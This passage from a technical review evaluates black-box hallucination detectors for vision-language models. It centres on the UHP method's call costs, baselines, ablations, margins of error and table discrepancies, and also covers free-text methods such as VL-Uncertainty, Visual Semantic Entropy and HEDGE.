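UHP's call totals fit the formula 2N + 2M + 2, where N is the number of altered images and M is the number of paraphrases of each statement. The four groups account for 2N + 2M of these calls. Ezzati and colleagues do not explain the other two, though one is presumably the original question. The smallest setting takes 10 calls and the largest takes 30. Writing and paraphrasing the statements takes another three calls to Phi-2, and the classifier adds negligible computation.

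Monitoring 10,000 answers a day would therefore take between 100,000 and 300,000 VLM calls. Each reply is one word, but every call includes an image, so most of the cost probably comes from the input. The delay need not grow with the number of calls, because the statements do not depend on the VLM's original answer and the system can send all the calls at once when Phi-2 has finished.

Ezzati and colleagues tested ten combinations of N and M on AMBER. Each cell gives AUC-ROC, then AUC-PR, in per cent:

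| Calls | N | M | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL-4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 73.1 / 48.6 | 81.7 / 58.1 | 76.4 / 40.6 |
| 14 | 2 | 4 | 72.1 / 49.5 | 81.0 / 58.2 | 77.3 / 41.9 |
| 14 | 4 | 2 | 73.3 / 50.0 | 82.0 / 62.9 | 78.3 / 43.0 |
| 18 | 4 | 4 | 73.8 / 50.3 | 82.2 / 66.0 | 79.2 / 43.7 |
| 18 | 6 | 2 | 74.0 / 51.7 | 82.8 / 66.1 | 79.2 / 44.5 |
| 22 | 6 | 4 | 74.5 / 52.4 | 83.8 / 66.4 | 79.2 / 46.6 |
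| 22 | 8 | 2 | 75.7 / 52.8 | 84.2 / 66.0 | 80.4 / 45.9 |
| 26 | 8 | 4 | 75.9 / 52.0 | 84.0 / 67.5 | 80.0 / 46.7 |
| 26 | 10 | 2 | 76.6 / 53.1 | 85.0 / 66.6 | 81.0 / 51.4 |
| 30 | 10 | 4 | 78.0 / 54.6 | 84.5 / 70.1 | 81.3 / 49.8 |

The first ten calls give 82% to 92% of the improvement in AUC-ROC over chance (50%) that thirty calls give. AUC-PR gains more from the extra twenty calls, especially for Qwen2.5-VL, where it rises from 58% to 70%. A team that checks only the riskiest answers may therefore have more reason to make them.

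For the same number of calls, extra images also help more than extra paraphrases. In four pairs of rows in the table, both rows use the same number of calls, giving twelve comparisons across the three VLMs. The row with more images has the higher AUC-ROC in all twelve and the higher AUC-PR in nine. The margins are small, at most 1.3 points of AUC-ROC, and the comparisons are not independent because they use the same test questions.

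Ezzati and colleagues conclude that performance levels off as the number of calls grows. This fits Qwen2.5-VL, whose AUC-ROC hardly changes after 22 calls, and to a lesser extent InternVL-4B, but InstructBLIP-7B is still improving at 30. The exact stopping point is uncertain. If 80 of the 400 test answers were wrong, an AUC-ROC of 84% would have a standard error of about three points, though estimates of the differences between settings on the same questions should be more precise.

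For a new VLM, two paraphrases and two to four images are a reasonable start. To find out whether more would help, a developer can collect replies to the labelled questions once, using the most paraphrases and images they would consider. They can then test each smaller setting by leaving out some of the replies to each question and retraining the classifier, which requires no further VLM calls.

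## What the reported results show

Ezzati and colleagues tested the thirty-call version of UHP on three open models: InstructBLIP-7B, Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-4B. They chose open models so that they could also run white-box detectors. They did not test any closed models, although black-box detectors are most useful for those.

### The twelve baselines

Ezzati and colleagues compare UHP with seven white-box and five black-box detectors:

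| Baseline | Access | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AvgProb, MaxProb | White-box | How improbable the answer's tokens were, on average or at the least likely token |
| AvgEnt, MaxEnt | White-box | How widely the VLM spread its probability over possible tokens, on average or at the most uncertain point |
| SeqLogProb | White-box | The log-probability of the answer as a whole |
| TokenSAR | White-box | Token probabilities, with more weight on tokens that matter to the meaning |
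| P_True | White-box | The probability the VLM gives to "true" when it judges its own answer |
| Question answering | Black-box | Whether resampled answers give the same replies to questions about the original |
| BERTScore | Black-box | How similar resampled answers are to the original, using text embeddings |
| Unigram | Black-box | How often the original's words occur in resampled answers |
| NLI | Black-box | Whether resampled answers contradict the original, according to a separate language model |
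| VL-Uncertainty | Black-box | The entropy of answers to blurred images and reworded questions |

Each baseline produces one number per answer. Ezzati and colleagues pass that number to the same pool of classifiers that they use for UHP, with the same labels and selection procedure. The baselines therefore benefit from labelled data too, but each of their classifiers receives one feature, while UHP's receives fourteen. The paper does not include a classifier that receives all five black-box scores together, which would be a natural control for testing the claim that a single score is not enough.

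Four of the black-box baselines are also poorly suited to this task. Question answering, BERTScore, Unigram and NLI come from SelfCheckGPT, which was designed for passages of text. Li and colleagues left them out of their own yes/no tests because the answers contain only "yes" or "no". For one-word answers, all four amount to roughly the same count of resampled answers that match the original.

The white-box comparison tests UHP against scores based on token probabilities, but leaves out the detector that did best in Li and colleagues' yes/no tests. That detector, a probe trained on hidden states, beat AvgProb by about 4.5%. It would have been the closest white-box equivalent to UHP because both learn from labelled examples. The results therefore don't show how UHP compares with the best use of white-box access.

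### UHP against the best baselines

The table gives AUC-ROC in per cent. For each kind of baseline, it includes only the one that scored best on the test questions. This slightly favours the baselines, since the best of several scores is partly luck.

| Benchmark | Model | UHP | Best white-box baseline | Best black-box baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMBER | InstructBLIP-7B | 78.03 | 67.99 (TokenSAR) | 60.41 (NLI) |
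| AMBER | Qwen2.5-VL | 84.47 | 75.37 (AvgEnt) | 76.06 (Unigram) |
| AMBER | InternVL-4B | 81.29 | 70.45 (MaxProb) | 62.57 (VL-Uncertainty) |
| PhD | InstructBLIP-7B | 60.45 | 63.25 (MaxEnt) | 61.11 (NLI) |
| PhD | Qwen2.5-VL | 79.12 | 74.49 (AvgProb) | 70.67 (BERTScore) |
| PhD | InternVL-4B | 72.29 | 60.08 (AvgEnt) | 69.02 (VL-Uncertainty) |

On AMBER, UHP beats the best of the twelve baselines by 8 to 11 points for every model. Its lead in AUC-PR is larger, at 13 to 20 points, so it is also better at ranking wrong answers near the top.

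On PhD, UHP beats the best baseline, black-box or not, by 4.6 points for Qwen2.5-VL and 3.3 points for InternVL-4B. For InstructBLIP, however, six of the twelve baselines have a higher AUC-ROC than UHP, including NLI, which is also black-box. Ezzati and colleagues mention only that AvgEnt's AUC-PR is slightly higher than UHP's, at 45.87% against 44.28%.

No baseline consistently ranks second. Unigram is the best black-box baseline for Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER but scores below BERTScore on PhD. VL-Uncertainty is the best black-box baseline for InternVL-4B on both benchmarks and the worst for InstructBLIP on AMBER. A developer could not know in advance which single score to use for a new model.

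### Removing parts of the detector

An ablation removes part of a method and measures how much performance falls. Ezzati and colleagues removed each of the four consistency groups in turn, then kept only two groups at a time. The table shows how many points of AUC-ROC UHP lost, calculated from the published scores:

| What the detector used | AMBER, InstructBLIP | AMBER, Qwen2.5-VL | AMBER, InternVL | PhD, InstructBLIP | PhD, Qwen2.5-VL | PhD, InternVL |
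|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All but ITA (altered images, affirmative) | 4.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 | 2.6 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| All but ITC (altered images, negated) | 8.4 | 3.5 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 3.4 |
| All but FSTA (paraphrases, affirmative) | 5.9 | 5.3 | 2.6 | 3.4 | 1.4 | 9.0 |
| All but FSTC (paraphrases, negated) | 4.8 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 3.2 | 2.4 | 5.5 |
| Altered images only | 6.0 | 4.4 | 2.8 | 10.0 | 2.6 | 8.4 |
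| Paraphrases only | 9.8 | 2.4 | 5.2 | 4.8 | 2.2 | 7.4 |
| Affirmative statements only | 6.3 | 11.0 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 6.7 | 8.3 |
| Negated statements only | 8.0 | 5.5 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 3.7 | 10.2 |

Removing the negated statements causes the largest loss, 11 points for Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER. Three other losses reach about 10 points. With only the altered images, InstructBLIP's score on PhD falls to 50.47%, about chance level.

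Removing one group usually lowers performance less than removing two, partly because the remaining groups overlap with the missing one. Without FSTC, for example, the detector still has replies to a negated statement in ITC. A small drop in performance after removing one group therefore doesn't mean that the group contains little information.

Ezzati and colleagues describe the loss from removing a component as 3–9% on AMBER, with a clearer decline on PhD. For single groups, the losses on AMBER range from 0.5 to 8.4 points, and four of the twelve are below 3. The average AUC-ROC loss is slightly smaller on PhD (3.4 points) than on AMBER (3.9 points), although accuracy falls more on PhD.

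The ablations also change the amount of data. The full detector uses 28 True/False replies, while a detector restricted to affirmative statements uses 14. Some of the loss could come from having fewer replies, whatever their polarity. The tests with fewer images and paraphrases allow a rough check, because some of those settings use all four groups but only 12 or 16 replies:

| AUC-ROC on AMBER | InstructBLIP-7B | Qwen2.5-VL | InternVL-4B |
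|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative only, 14 replies | 71.69 | 73.45 | 78.48 |
| All four groups, 12 replies (four images, two paraphrases) | 73.27 | 82.03 | 78.30 |
| All four groups, 16 replies (four images, four paraphrases) | 73.78 | 82.19 | 79.20 |

With a similar number of replies, including negated statements adds nearly 9 points for Qwen2.5-VL, about 2 for InstructBLIP and almost nothing for InternVL-4B. A developer limited to 14 calls therefore has a strong reason to include them with Qwen2.5-VL, but not with InternVL-4B.

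In the ablations, each model does better with the same polarity on both AMBER and PhD. Negated statements are more useful for Qwen2.5-VL, and affirmative ones are more useful for InstructBLIP and InternVL-4B. This agreement is modest evidence that the models really differ. The better choice between image changes and paraphrases varies more by benchmark. InstructBLIP and InternVL-4B do better with image changes alone on AMBER but with paraphrases alone on PhD.

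### Within-group and between-group features

Another ablation keeps all the replies but gives the classifier only some of the fourteen features. The within-group features are the eight QA and PA values, and the between-group features are the six BG values.

| AUC-ROC | AMBER, InstructBLIP | AMBER, Qwen2.5-VL | AMBER, InternVL | PhD, InstructBLIP | PhD, Qwen2.5-VL | PhD, InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
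| Within-group only | 62.49 | 81.52 | 77.76 | 59.43 | 78.40 | 68.12 |
| Between-group only | 57.94 | 74.45 | 78.32 | 55.51 | 65.56 | 59.21 |
| All fourteen | 78.03 | 84.47 | 81.29 | 60.45 | 79.12 | 72.29 |

Ezzati and colleagues conclude that within-group features do better than between-group features across all metrics and models. Their table has one exception, InternVL-4B on AMBER, where the between-group features have the higher AUC-ROC. It makes sense that between-group features are generally weaker, because on their own they cannot separate unanimous support from unanimous contradiction.

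Adding the between-group (BG) features to the within-group ones raises AUC-ROC by 0.7 to 4.2 points in five of the six cases, and by 15.5 points in the sixth, InstructBLIP on AMBER. Ezzati and colleagues use the sixth case as their example of how the two kinds of feature work together, but the score from the within-group features alone is suspiciously low in that case.

The within-group features include the four QA values, which determine all the others, so this classifier had at least as much information as one that uses only the paraphrase groups. Yet it scored 62.49%, while the paraphrase-only detector scored 68.25% and all the other ablations scored higher still. Missing information cannot explain the lower score. The classifier may have been a poor choice or badly fitted, or the table may contain an error, so the 15.5-point gap is weak evidence that between-group features matter.

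### The margin of error

A test set of 400 questions is a sample, and a different 400 would give a different AUC-ROC. Hanley and McNeil (1982), in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*, derive a standard error for this variation. For an AUC-ROC of A, measured on w wrong answers and r right ones, it is:

SE = √{[A(1 − A) + (w − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (r − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (w × r)}

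Q₁ is the probability that two randomly chosen wrong answers both get a higher risk score than a randomly chosen right one. Q₂ is the probability that one wrong answer gets a higher score than two right ones. Without the individual scores, Hanley and McNeil approximate them as:

Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

They found that the result changes little with the assumed distribution of scores.

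Ezzati and colleagues don't report how many of the 400 test answers were wrong. InstructBLIP was right on 76.5% of AMBER's questions when Wang and colleagues tested it, so 90 wrong answers is a reasonable assumption. With A = 0.78, w = 90 and r = 310, the standard error is 0.031, or about 3 percentage points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends two standard errors either way, from 72% to 84%.

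The standard error depends more on the number of wrong answers than on the total. If only 40 of the 400 answers were wrong, it would be 4.4 points.

A difference between two detectors is more uncertain if each has its own test questions. If each detector's score has a standard error of 3.1 points, the difference has a standard error of √(3.1² + 3.1²), or about 4.3, and must exceed 8.5 points to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Detecting small differences takes far more data. Hanley and McNeil calculate that, with a one-sided test, an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 82.5% and 90% takes 176 cases of each kind per detector. By the same formula, a difference between 78% and 81% takes about 1,400 of each.

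### Comparing detectors on the same questions

Two detectors tested on the same questions tend to be lucky or unlucky together. If a sample happens to contain many errors that are easy to spot, both scores rise, and the difference between them changes less than either score. In *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983), a follow-up to the earlier paper, the correlation between the two scores reduces the standard error of the difference:

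SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × correlation × SE₁ × SE₂)

Nobody outside the project can calculate the correlation from the published tables, because it depends on the scores of individual answers. The table below shows what different values would imply for the 48 losses in the ablation table, treating every score as if its standard error were 3.1 points:

| Correlation | Standard error of the difference | Difference needed | Losses that exceed it |
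|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3 | 8.5 | 5 of 48 |
| 0.5 | 3.1 | 6.0 | 14 of 48 |
| 0.8 | 1.9 | 3.8 | 26 of 48 |
| 0.9 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 35 of 48 |

A full detector and one with a group removed share most of their replies, so a correlation of 0.8 between them is plausible. Even at that correlation, only 9 of the 24 losses from removing a single group are statistically significant. The 11-point loss for Qwen2.5-VL without negation is significant at any of these correlations. The 0.5-point loss for InternVL-4B without FSTC is indistinguishable from zero.

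The score drops in all 48 comparisons, which would be surprising if the groups contributed nothing. But the drops are not independent, because each column compares eight ablations with the same full score. If the full detector scored high by chance on those 400 questions, all eight drops in the column are too large.

A developer who has the individual scores can avoid these assumptions by using a paired bootstrap, which resamples the test answers many times and compares the detectors on each resample. *pROC*, a software package for analysing ROC curves, by default draws 2,000 resamples, each with the same numbers of wrong and right answers as the original sample. It then divides the observed difference in AUC-ROC by the standard deviation of the differences across the resamples. The difference is significant at the 5% level if this ratio is above about 2 or below about -2.

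Pairing helps only if both detectors are scored on the same resampled answers each time. Since AMBER has several questions about each image, it is safer to resample images and keep each image's questions together.

The bootstrap measures uncertainty from the choice of test questions, but it keeps the trained classifiers fixed. A different training set might have led to a different choice among the 181 candidate classifiers. To check this, the developer can split the 2,000 questions into training and test sets in many ways, retrain both detectors each time, and measure how much the difference between them varies.

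Repeated splits put the same questions in many training and test sets, so twenty splits do not provide twenty independent results. Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, simulated comparisons between models with equal expected performance. Standard tests that treated the splits as independent should have had a false-positive rate of 5%. The rate was about 19% with ten-fold cross-validation, where each tenth of the data serves as the test set once, and rose to 77% when the whole procedure was repeated 30 times.

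Repeating the splits more times makes this worse because any finite dataset slightly favours one of the two models by chance. If a test counts every split as new data, even a tiny difference eventually becomes significant. The developer can still use the spread across splits to describe stability, but a significance test has to account for the overlap between splits. Zeng and colleagues propose a test that splits the data in half to obtain pairs of independent results.

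UHP's published results come from a single split, without confidence intervals or significance tests. This is common. Zeng and colleagues found that 54% of 1,875 biomedical studies comparing model performance did not clearly report either. Better estimates for UHP would need few extra resources, because the VLM replies for all 2,000 questions already exist. Five-fold cross-validation would test every question once, which would raise the number of errors from 90 to 450 and reduce the standard error at an AUC-ROC of 78% to roughly 1.4 points.

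### Accuracy and the always-"correct" rule

The paper also reports accuracy, the share of answers that the detector correctly classifies as right or wrong. The obvious baseline is a rule that labels every answer right. It detects no errors, but its accuracy equals the share of questions that the VLM answers correctly.

For InstructBLIP on AMBER, a rule that accepts every answer as correct would score about 75% on a sample with equal numbers of "yes" and "no" questions. This estimate is based on Wang and colleagues' results, in which the model got 79% of the "no" questions right and its overall accuracy and precision imply about 72% on the "yes" questions. UHP scores 77.4%, perhaps two points higher than the rule. All twelve baselines score lower than the rule, at 68% or less.

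For the other models, the AUC-PR of a nearly random detector gives a rough estimate of the share of wrong answers, since chance AUC-PR equals that share. For InternVL-4B on PhD, TokenSAR has an AUC-ROC of 51.07% and an AUC-PR of 26.44%, so about 26% of the answers were probably wrong, and labeling every answer correct would give an accuracy of about 74%. UHP's accuracy is 78.98%. P_True has an accuracy of 74.25% and an AUC-PR of 26.20%, as would a classifier that labeled almost every answer correct. Ezzati and colleagues describe this combination as instability.

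By the same method, roughly a third of InstructBLIP's answers on PhD appear to have been wrong. Labelling every answer "correct" would then score about 67%, close to UHP's 68.73%. UHP's accuracy is 85.89% for Qwen2.5-VL on AMBER, but the model itself may be almost as accurate. Wang and colleagues measured accuracies of 81.2% for the older Qwen-VL and 83.4% for GPT-4V.

Given these comparisons, accuracy is a poor basis for comparing detectors unless the paper also gives the VLM's error rate. A detector that prioritizes catching errors will flag many right answers and lose accuracy, but its ranking of answers may still be useful.

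### Discrepancies in the published tables

The clearest mistake is in the equal-budget comparison, which sets UHP's ten-call version beside baselines that use ten or eleven calls. The caption gives the benchmark as AMBER, and UHP's scores are indeed from AMBER. But every baseline score in the table matches the PhD results. Replacing them with the AMBER scores gives:

| Model | UHP, 10 calls | Best baseline as printed | Best black-box baseline on AMBER | Printed lead | Corrected lead |
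|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL | 81.66 | 70.67 (BERTScore) | 76.06 (Unigram) | 10.99 | 5.60 |
| InternVL-4B | 76.38 | 69.02 (VL-Uncertainty) | 62.57 (VL-Uncertainty) | 7.36 | 13.81 |

The correction halves UHP's lead for Qwen2.5-VL and nearly doubles it for InternVL-4B. The table omits InstructBLIP, but UHP leads NLI by 12.64 points on that model in the AMBER results. UHP therefore does better on the same budget for all three models, though its 5.6-point lead for Qwen2.5-VL may be within the margin of error.

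The abstract reports gains over the strongest black-box methods, and the introduction gives the largest gains on PhD as 13.26 points of AUC-ROC and 16.55 of AUC-PR. Both figures are for Qwen2.5-VL, but the AUC-ROC gain is over Unigram, which scores 65.86%, while the AUC-PR gain is over BERTScore. BERTScore is the strongest black-box baseline on both measures, and the AUC-ROC gain over it is 8.45 points. The corresponding figures for AMBER, 18.72 and 20.07 points, are correct.

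Some baseline results for Qwen2.5-VL are the same on both benchmarks, AMBER and PhD. P_True has the same accuracy, AUC-ROC and AUC-PR on both, to two decimal places, and so does TokenSAR. MaxEnt has the same AUC-ROC and AUC-PR on both, and SeqLogProb the same AUC-PR. Benchmarks with different questions would almost never produce such matches, so somebody probably copied values from one table to the other. Going by the printed values, none of these four methods is the best white-box baseline on either benchmark, but the correct values could be higher.

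The number of test questions also seems to vary. An accuracy must equal a whole number of questions divided by the size of the test set. Most baseline accuracies on AMBER fit 400 questions, but UHP's for Qwen2.5-VL, such as 84.10%, 82.05% and 76.66%, fit 390. On PhD, nearly all the accuracies of the four SelfCheckGPT baselines fit 384. Perhaps the researchers dropped questions where a reply was neither True nor False. Ten missing questions could explain UHP's eight-point lead over Unigram only if nearly all of them were errors that UHP would have ranked as safe. A paired comparison would still have to use only the questions that both detectors scored.

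UHP still leads on AMBER after these corrections. If each test set contains 90 errors, its lead over the best of the twelve baselines is at least two standard errors for each of the three models, even without allowing for pairing. On PhD, the leads for Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL-4B and the deficit for InstructBLIP are each about one standard error or less, so a different set of 400 questions could reverse any of them.

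## Detecting errors in free-text answers

UHP can count its replies directly because each one is True or False. When a VLM answers in its own words, a detector first has to identify which replies mean the same thing. Asked what animal is on the sofa, the VLM might reply "A cat" one time and "It's a cat" the next. A program that compared the text would wrongly record a disagreement. A longer answer can also be partly wrong, such as a caption that correctly identifies the cat but misstates the colour of the sofa.

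Some detectors group whole answers by meaning and measure how widely they spread. Others split an answer into separate claims and check each one.

### VL-Uncertainty step by step

Zhang and colleagues group whole answers. Their method, VL-Uncertainty, works as follows:

1. The VLM answers the original question at a temperature of 0.1. This is the answer that the detector judges.
2. The method makes five copies of the image, each more blurred than the last.
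3. Qwen2.5-3B, a small text-only model, rewords the question five times at temperatures from 0.1 to 0.5. Higher temperatures give freer rewordings.
4. The method pairs the mildest blur with the mildest rewording, and so on up to the strongest. The VLM answers each of the five pairs at a raised temperature.
5. A language model checks every two answers for entailment in both directions. One answer entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. Two answers join the same cluster only if each entails the other.
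6. The method computes the entropy of the clusters, U = −Σ pₖ log pₖ, where pₖ is the share of the five answers in cluster k.
7. If U is above 1, the method flags the original answer as a hallucination.

Five answers can split in seven ways. The value of U depends on the base of the logarithm, which Zhang and colleagues do not state:

| Cluster sizes | Entropy, base 2 (bits) | Entropy, natural logarithm |
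|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 0.722 | 0.500 |
| 3, 2 | 0.971 | 0.673 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.371 | 0.950 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 1.522 | 1.055 |
| 2, 1, 1, 1 | 1.922 | 1.332 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 2.322 | 1.609 |

When five answers split 2-2-1 into clusters, the two larger clusters each contribute 0.4 × 1.322 = 0.529 bits to the entropy and the single answer contributes 0.2 × 2.322 = 0.464 bits, for a total of 1.522 bits.

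With either base, a threshold of 1 never flags an answer when the five replies have only two meanings. Yes/no questions allow only two meanings, so the published threshold would accept every answer to a yes/no question. This didn't affect the comparison with UHP, where a trained classifier set the cut-off.

The entropy also leaves out the answer being checked. If the original answer was "A dog" and all five later replies are "A cat", the entropy is 0 and the method treats "A dog" as safe.

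On MM-Vet, VL-Uncertainty correctly classified 64% to 82% of answers from ten VLMs as right or wrong. It beat semantic entropy without edits for all ten, by 0.9 to 11 percentage points. These figures are accuracies, so they depend on how often each VLM was wrong.

The results also depend heavily on the model that rewords the questions. For LLaVA1.5-7B, accuracy was 82% with the 3-billion-parameter model, but 51% with the 0.5-billion version and 73% with the 7-billion version. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the smallest models cannot reword complex questions faithfully and that the largest adds unnecessary detail. A developer would have to repeat this comparison for a new VLM and would need labelled answers to do so.

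### Harmless variety and contradiction

Entropy depends on how many clusters there are and how large they are, but not on what the answers mean. Suppose the photograph shows a ginger cat and a VLM gives one of these two sets of answers:

| Set | Answers | Clusters | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless variety | "A cat" twice, "A ginger cat" twice, "A pet" once | 2, 2, 1 | 1.522 bits |
| Contradiction | "A cat" three times, "A dog" twice | 3, 2 | 0.971 bits |

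The answers in the harmless set are all true of the same animal, but they still form three clusters because "A ginger cat" entails "A cat" but not the reverse. The other set has lower entropy, even though at least two of its answers must be wrong if there is only one animal.

Shi, Yue and colleagues (2026) raise this objection in *Not All Inconsistency is Equal*, using an example with the same two entropies. They also built a small test in which "Cut apple" and "Process fruit" represented harmless variety, and "Cut apple" and "Wash banana" represented conflict. All the existing scores they tried rated the harmless set as more uncertain.

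Their remedy replaces entropy with two scores, one for divergence and one for conflict. It uses Dempster-Shafer theory, a way of reasoning with evidence that allows some belief to remain uncommitted. The method measures how similar each answer is to the members of each cluster and turns these similarities into shares pₖ that add up to 1. If the shares are nearly equal, the answer doesn't clearly belong anywhere, so most of its belief stays uncommitted. The uncommitted part u is the entropy of the shares divided by its maximum. The belief that answer i gives to cluster k is then:

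mᵢ(k) = (1 − u) × pₖ

Divergence, d, is the sum of the distances between the clusters' average beliefs. Conflict between two answers is the total belief that they place in different clusters:

κ(i, j) = Σ mᵢ(k) × mⱼ(l), over all k ≠ l

The method averages this over pairs of answers from different clusters, then over pairs of clusters. The two scores combine into one measure of uncertainty:

Uncertainty = 1 − (½ e^(−d) + ½ e^(−κ))

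Suppose ten answers form two clusters. In one case the clusters are far apart, and every answer has a share of 0.9 in its own cluster and 0.1 in the other. In the other case they are close together, with shares of 0.6 and 0.4:

| Clusters | Uncommitted belief | Divergence | Conflict | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far apart (0.9 and 0.1) | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Close together (0.6 and 0.4) | 0.97 | 0.006 | 0.0004 | 0.003 |

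Entropy would be the same in both cases.

Both scores are computed from the same similarities, and neither tests whether two answers contradict each other, despite the name "conflict". "Cut apple" and "Wash banana" are very different, but one person could do both. "The bus is red" and "The bus is blue" contradict each other, but a similarity measure might rate them as similar because they share most of their words.

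The formulas also ignore cluster size, so one stray answer out of ten gets the same score as an even split unless the similarities differ. Entropy distinguishes the two cases, giving 0.469 bits for the stray answer and 1 bit for the even split.

Shi and colleagues tested 13 open VLMs. For each question, they used ten pairs, each with a blurred image and a reworded question. They kept the VLM's temperature at 0.1, so most of the variation in its answers should come from these edits. On VQA-RAD, a set of questions about medical scans, their new score had an AUC-ROC of 59.4% to 69.9% across the models, compared with 58.1% to 69.0% for plain entropy computed from the same answers. The new score was higher for 12 of the 13 models, but only by 0.9 points on average. On MM-Vet-V2, a general test, it was higher for all 13, by 1.2 points on average.

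Such a consistent gain is probably real, but it is small for an elaborate method. Separating the two scores also does little to improve the ranking. On VQA-RAD, the better score alone came within about half a point of the combination for every model. A developer might still want to see both scores, because they help show why an answer looks uncertain.

### Changing only the image

Both of these methods change the image and the wording together, so a developer can't tell which change made the answers vary. Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Semantic Entropy*, tested this by pairing each of several rewordings of a question with each of several noisy copies of an image and giving every pair to VLMs. They grouped the answers by meaning and measured how much of each group came from a single rewording or a single copy. For Qwen2.5-VL, 54% of a typical group came from one rewording and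 39% from one copy. The share from one rewording was also larger for the other three VLMs they tested, by 3 to 11 percentage points.

They conclude that joint changes mostly measure sensitivity to wording, which is a reason to test image changes on their own. The scores from joint changes can still be useful, because answers that depend on wording may also be wrong more often.

Visual Semantic Entropy keeps the question fixed and adds a small amount of random pixel noise to ten copies of the image. The VLM answers at a temperature of 1.0. After grouping the answers, the method picks from each cluster the answer that is closest to the others in it, called the prototype. The uncertainty is the average distance between two prototypes drawn at random according to cluster size:

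U = Σ wₖ × wₗ × distance(k, l), over all k ≠ l

Here wₖ is the share of answers in cluster k. In the cat example, if the distance between "A cat" and "A dog" is 0.9 and all distances in the harmless set are 0.2, the contradictory answers score 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.43 and the harmless ones score 0.13. Entropy ranks the two sets in the opposite order. Unlike the formulas of Shi and colleagues, this score takes cluster size into account.

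Ta and colleagues tested the method on A-OKVQA, a set of questions that need common knowledge as well as the picture. The table gives AUC-ROC in per cent:

| Model | Semantic entropy, no edits | Semantic entropy with noise | Visual Semantic Entropy | VL-Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 70.2 | 76.1 | 78.3 | 75.6 |
| Gemma3-4B | 73.2 | 77.5 | 77.8 | 71.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 74.7 | 78.8 | 79.8 | 70.6 |

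Most of the gain comes from the noise, which improves ordinary semantic entropy by 4 to 6 points. The distance between prototypes adds another 0.3 to 2.2 points. The edits work better than plain resampling here, unlike the blur and rewording in VLM-UQBench. The tasks differ, but the rewording may also have contributed to the failure to beat resampling in VLM-UQBench.

Visual Semantic Entropy's advantage over semantic entropy is smaller elsewhere. On OK-VQA, it was about one point for three of the four models and six points for LLaVA-NeXT.

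The distance measure matters more than the choice between many of these scores. Ta and colleagues normally measure distance with a language model trained to recognise entailment. When they replaced it with cosine similarity from a small embedding model, AUC-ROC on A-OKVQA fell from 78.3% to 68.5% for Qwen2.5-VL and from 77.8% to 65.7% for Gemma3. Developers should therefore check by hand that the answers are grouped sensibly before comparing scoring formulas.

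### HEDGE: clean and distorted images side by side

HEDGE, a testing framework by Gautam, Riegler and Halvorsen (2025), in *HEDGE*, collects answers to the original image as well as to altered ones. The VLM gives one answer at a temperature of 0.1, then n answers about the clean image and n about distorted copies at a temperature of 1.0. The distortions include slight rotation, shifts, colour changes and noise. HEDGE groups all the answers and computes three existing scores:

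- RadFlag is the share of clean-image answers that fall outside the original answer's cluster. It is the free-text counterpart of one minus question-aligned agreement, and it does catch a unanimous change from "A dog" to "A cat".
- Semantic entropy measures the spread of the clean-image answers.
- VASE (Vision-Amplified Semantic Entropy) raises each meaning's share by the amount it fell under distortion, rescales the shares and computes their entropy.

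Only RadFlag is strictly black-box here, because HEDGE also uses token probabilities for the other two.

Gautam and colleagues varied how long the answers could be. With n = 10, Qwen2.5-VL-7B and entailment-based grouping of the answers alone, the AUC-ROC in per cent was:

| Data and answer style | RadFlag | Semantic entropy | VASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-RAD, shortest label | 74.7 | 76.4 | 75.0 |
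| VQA-RAD, short phrase | 74.5 | 73.8 | 73.9 |
| VQA-RAD, default | 74.0 | 73.3 | 73.3 |
| VQA-RAD, one sentence | 69.7 | 70.7 | 73.0 |
| KvasirVQA-x1, shortest label | 74.5 | 74.1 | 78.3 |
| KvasirVQA-x1, short phrase | 80.2 | 81.4 | 84.5 |
| KvasirVQA-x1, default | 83.9 | 86.6 | 87.7 |
| KvasirVQA-x1, one sentence | 81.8 | 83.3 | 84.1 |

On KvasirVQA-x1, a dataset of gut endoscopy images, VASE has the highest score in every row, but on VQA-RAD it leads only for one-sentence answers. RadFlag is never more than 4.3 points behind VASE and needs neither probabilities nor distorted images, so it is a strong, simple baseline for developers who have only API access.

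The VLM being checked makes a larger difference. On KvasirVQA-x1 with the shortest labels, the same three scores reached only 55% to 56% for Med-Gemma, a model trained for medical use.

Gautam and colleagues recommend sampling 10 to 15 answers for the clean image and as many for distorted versions, because larger samples usually added no more than one or two points. With n = 1, semantic entropy performs at chance because there is no second answer to compare with the first. RadFlag scored 55% to 68% on VQA-RAD at that sample size, depending on the answer style and the grouping method.

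For the same model and dataset, Shi and colleagues measured an AUC-ROC of 65.0% with their own score and 64.3% with plain entropy. The gap between the two studies is larger than most gaps between scores within either study. Its cause is unclear because the studies differ in temperature, edits, labels and possibly questions. Comparing AUC-ROC figures from different papers on free text is therefore a poor way to judge which formula is better.

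### No single score wins everywhere

The broadest comparison of such scores covers text-only models. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, tested 24 methods on four models and four dataset settings. The methods ask the model how confident it is, compare repeated answers, examine the model's explanations, have several models or agents interact, or combine several of these signals.

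No method was consistently the best. When the possible answers were known in advance, as in multiple choice, methods that used the list of options had a clearer advantage. For open questions, the methods that did well had the model weigh several candidate answers, averaged its stated confidence over many samples, or combined different signals. Methods that combined signals did well under most conditions.

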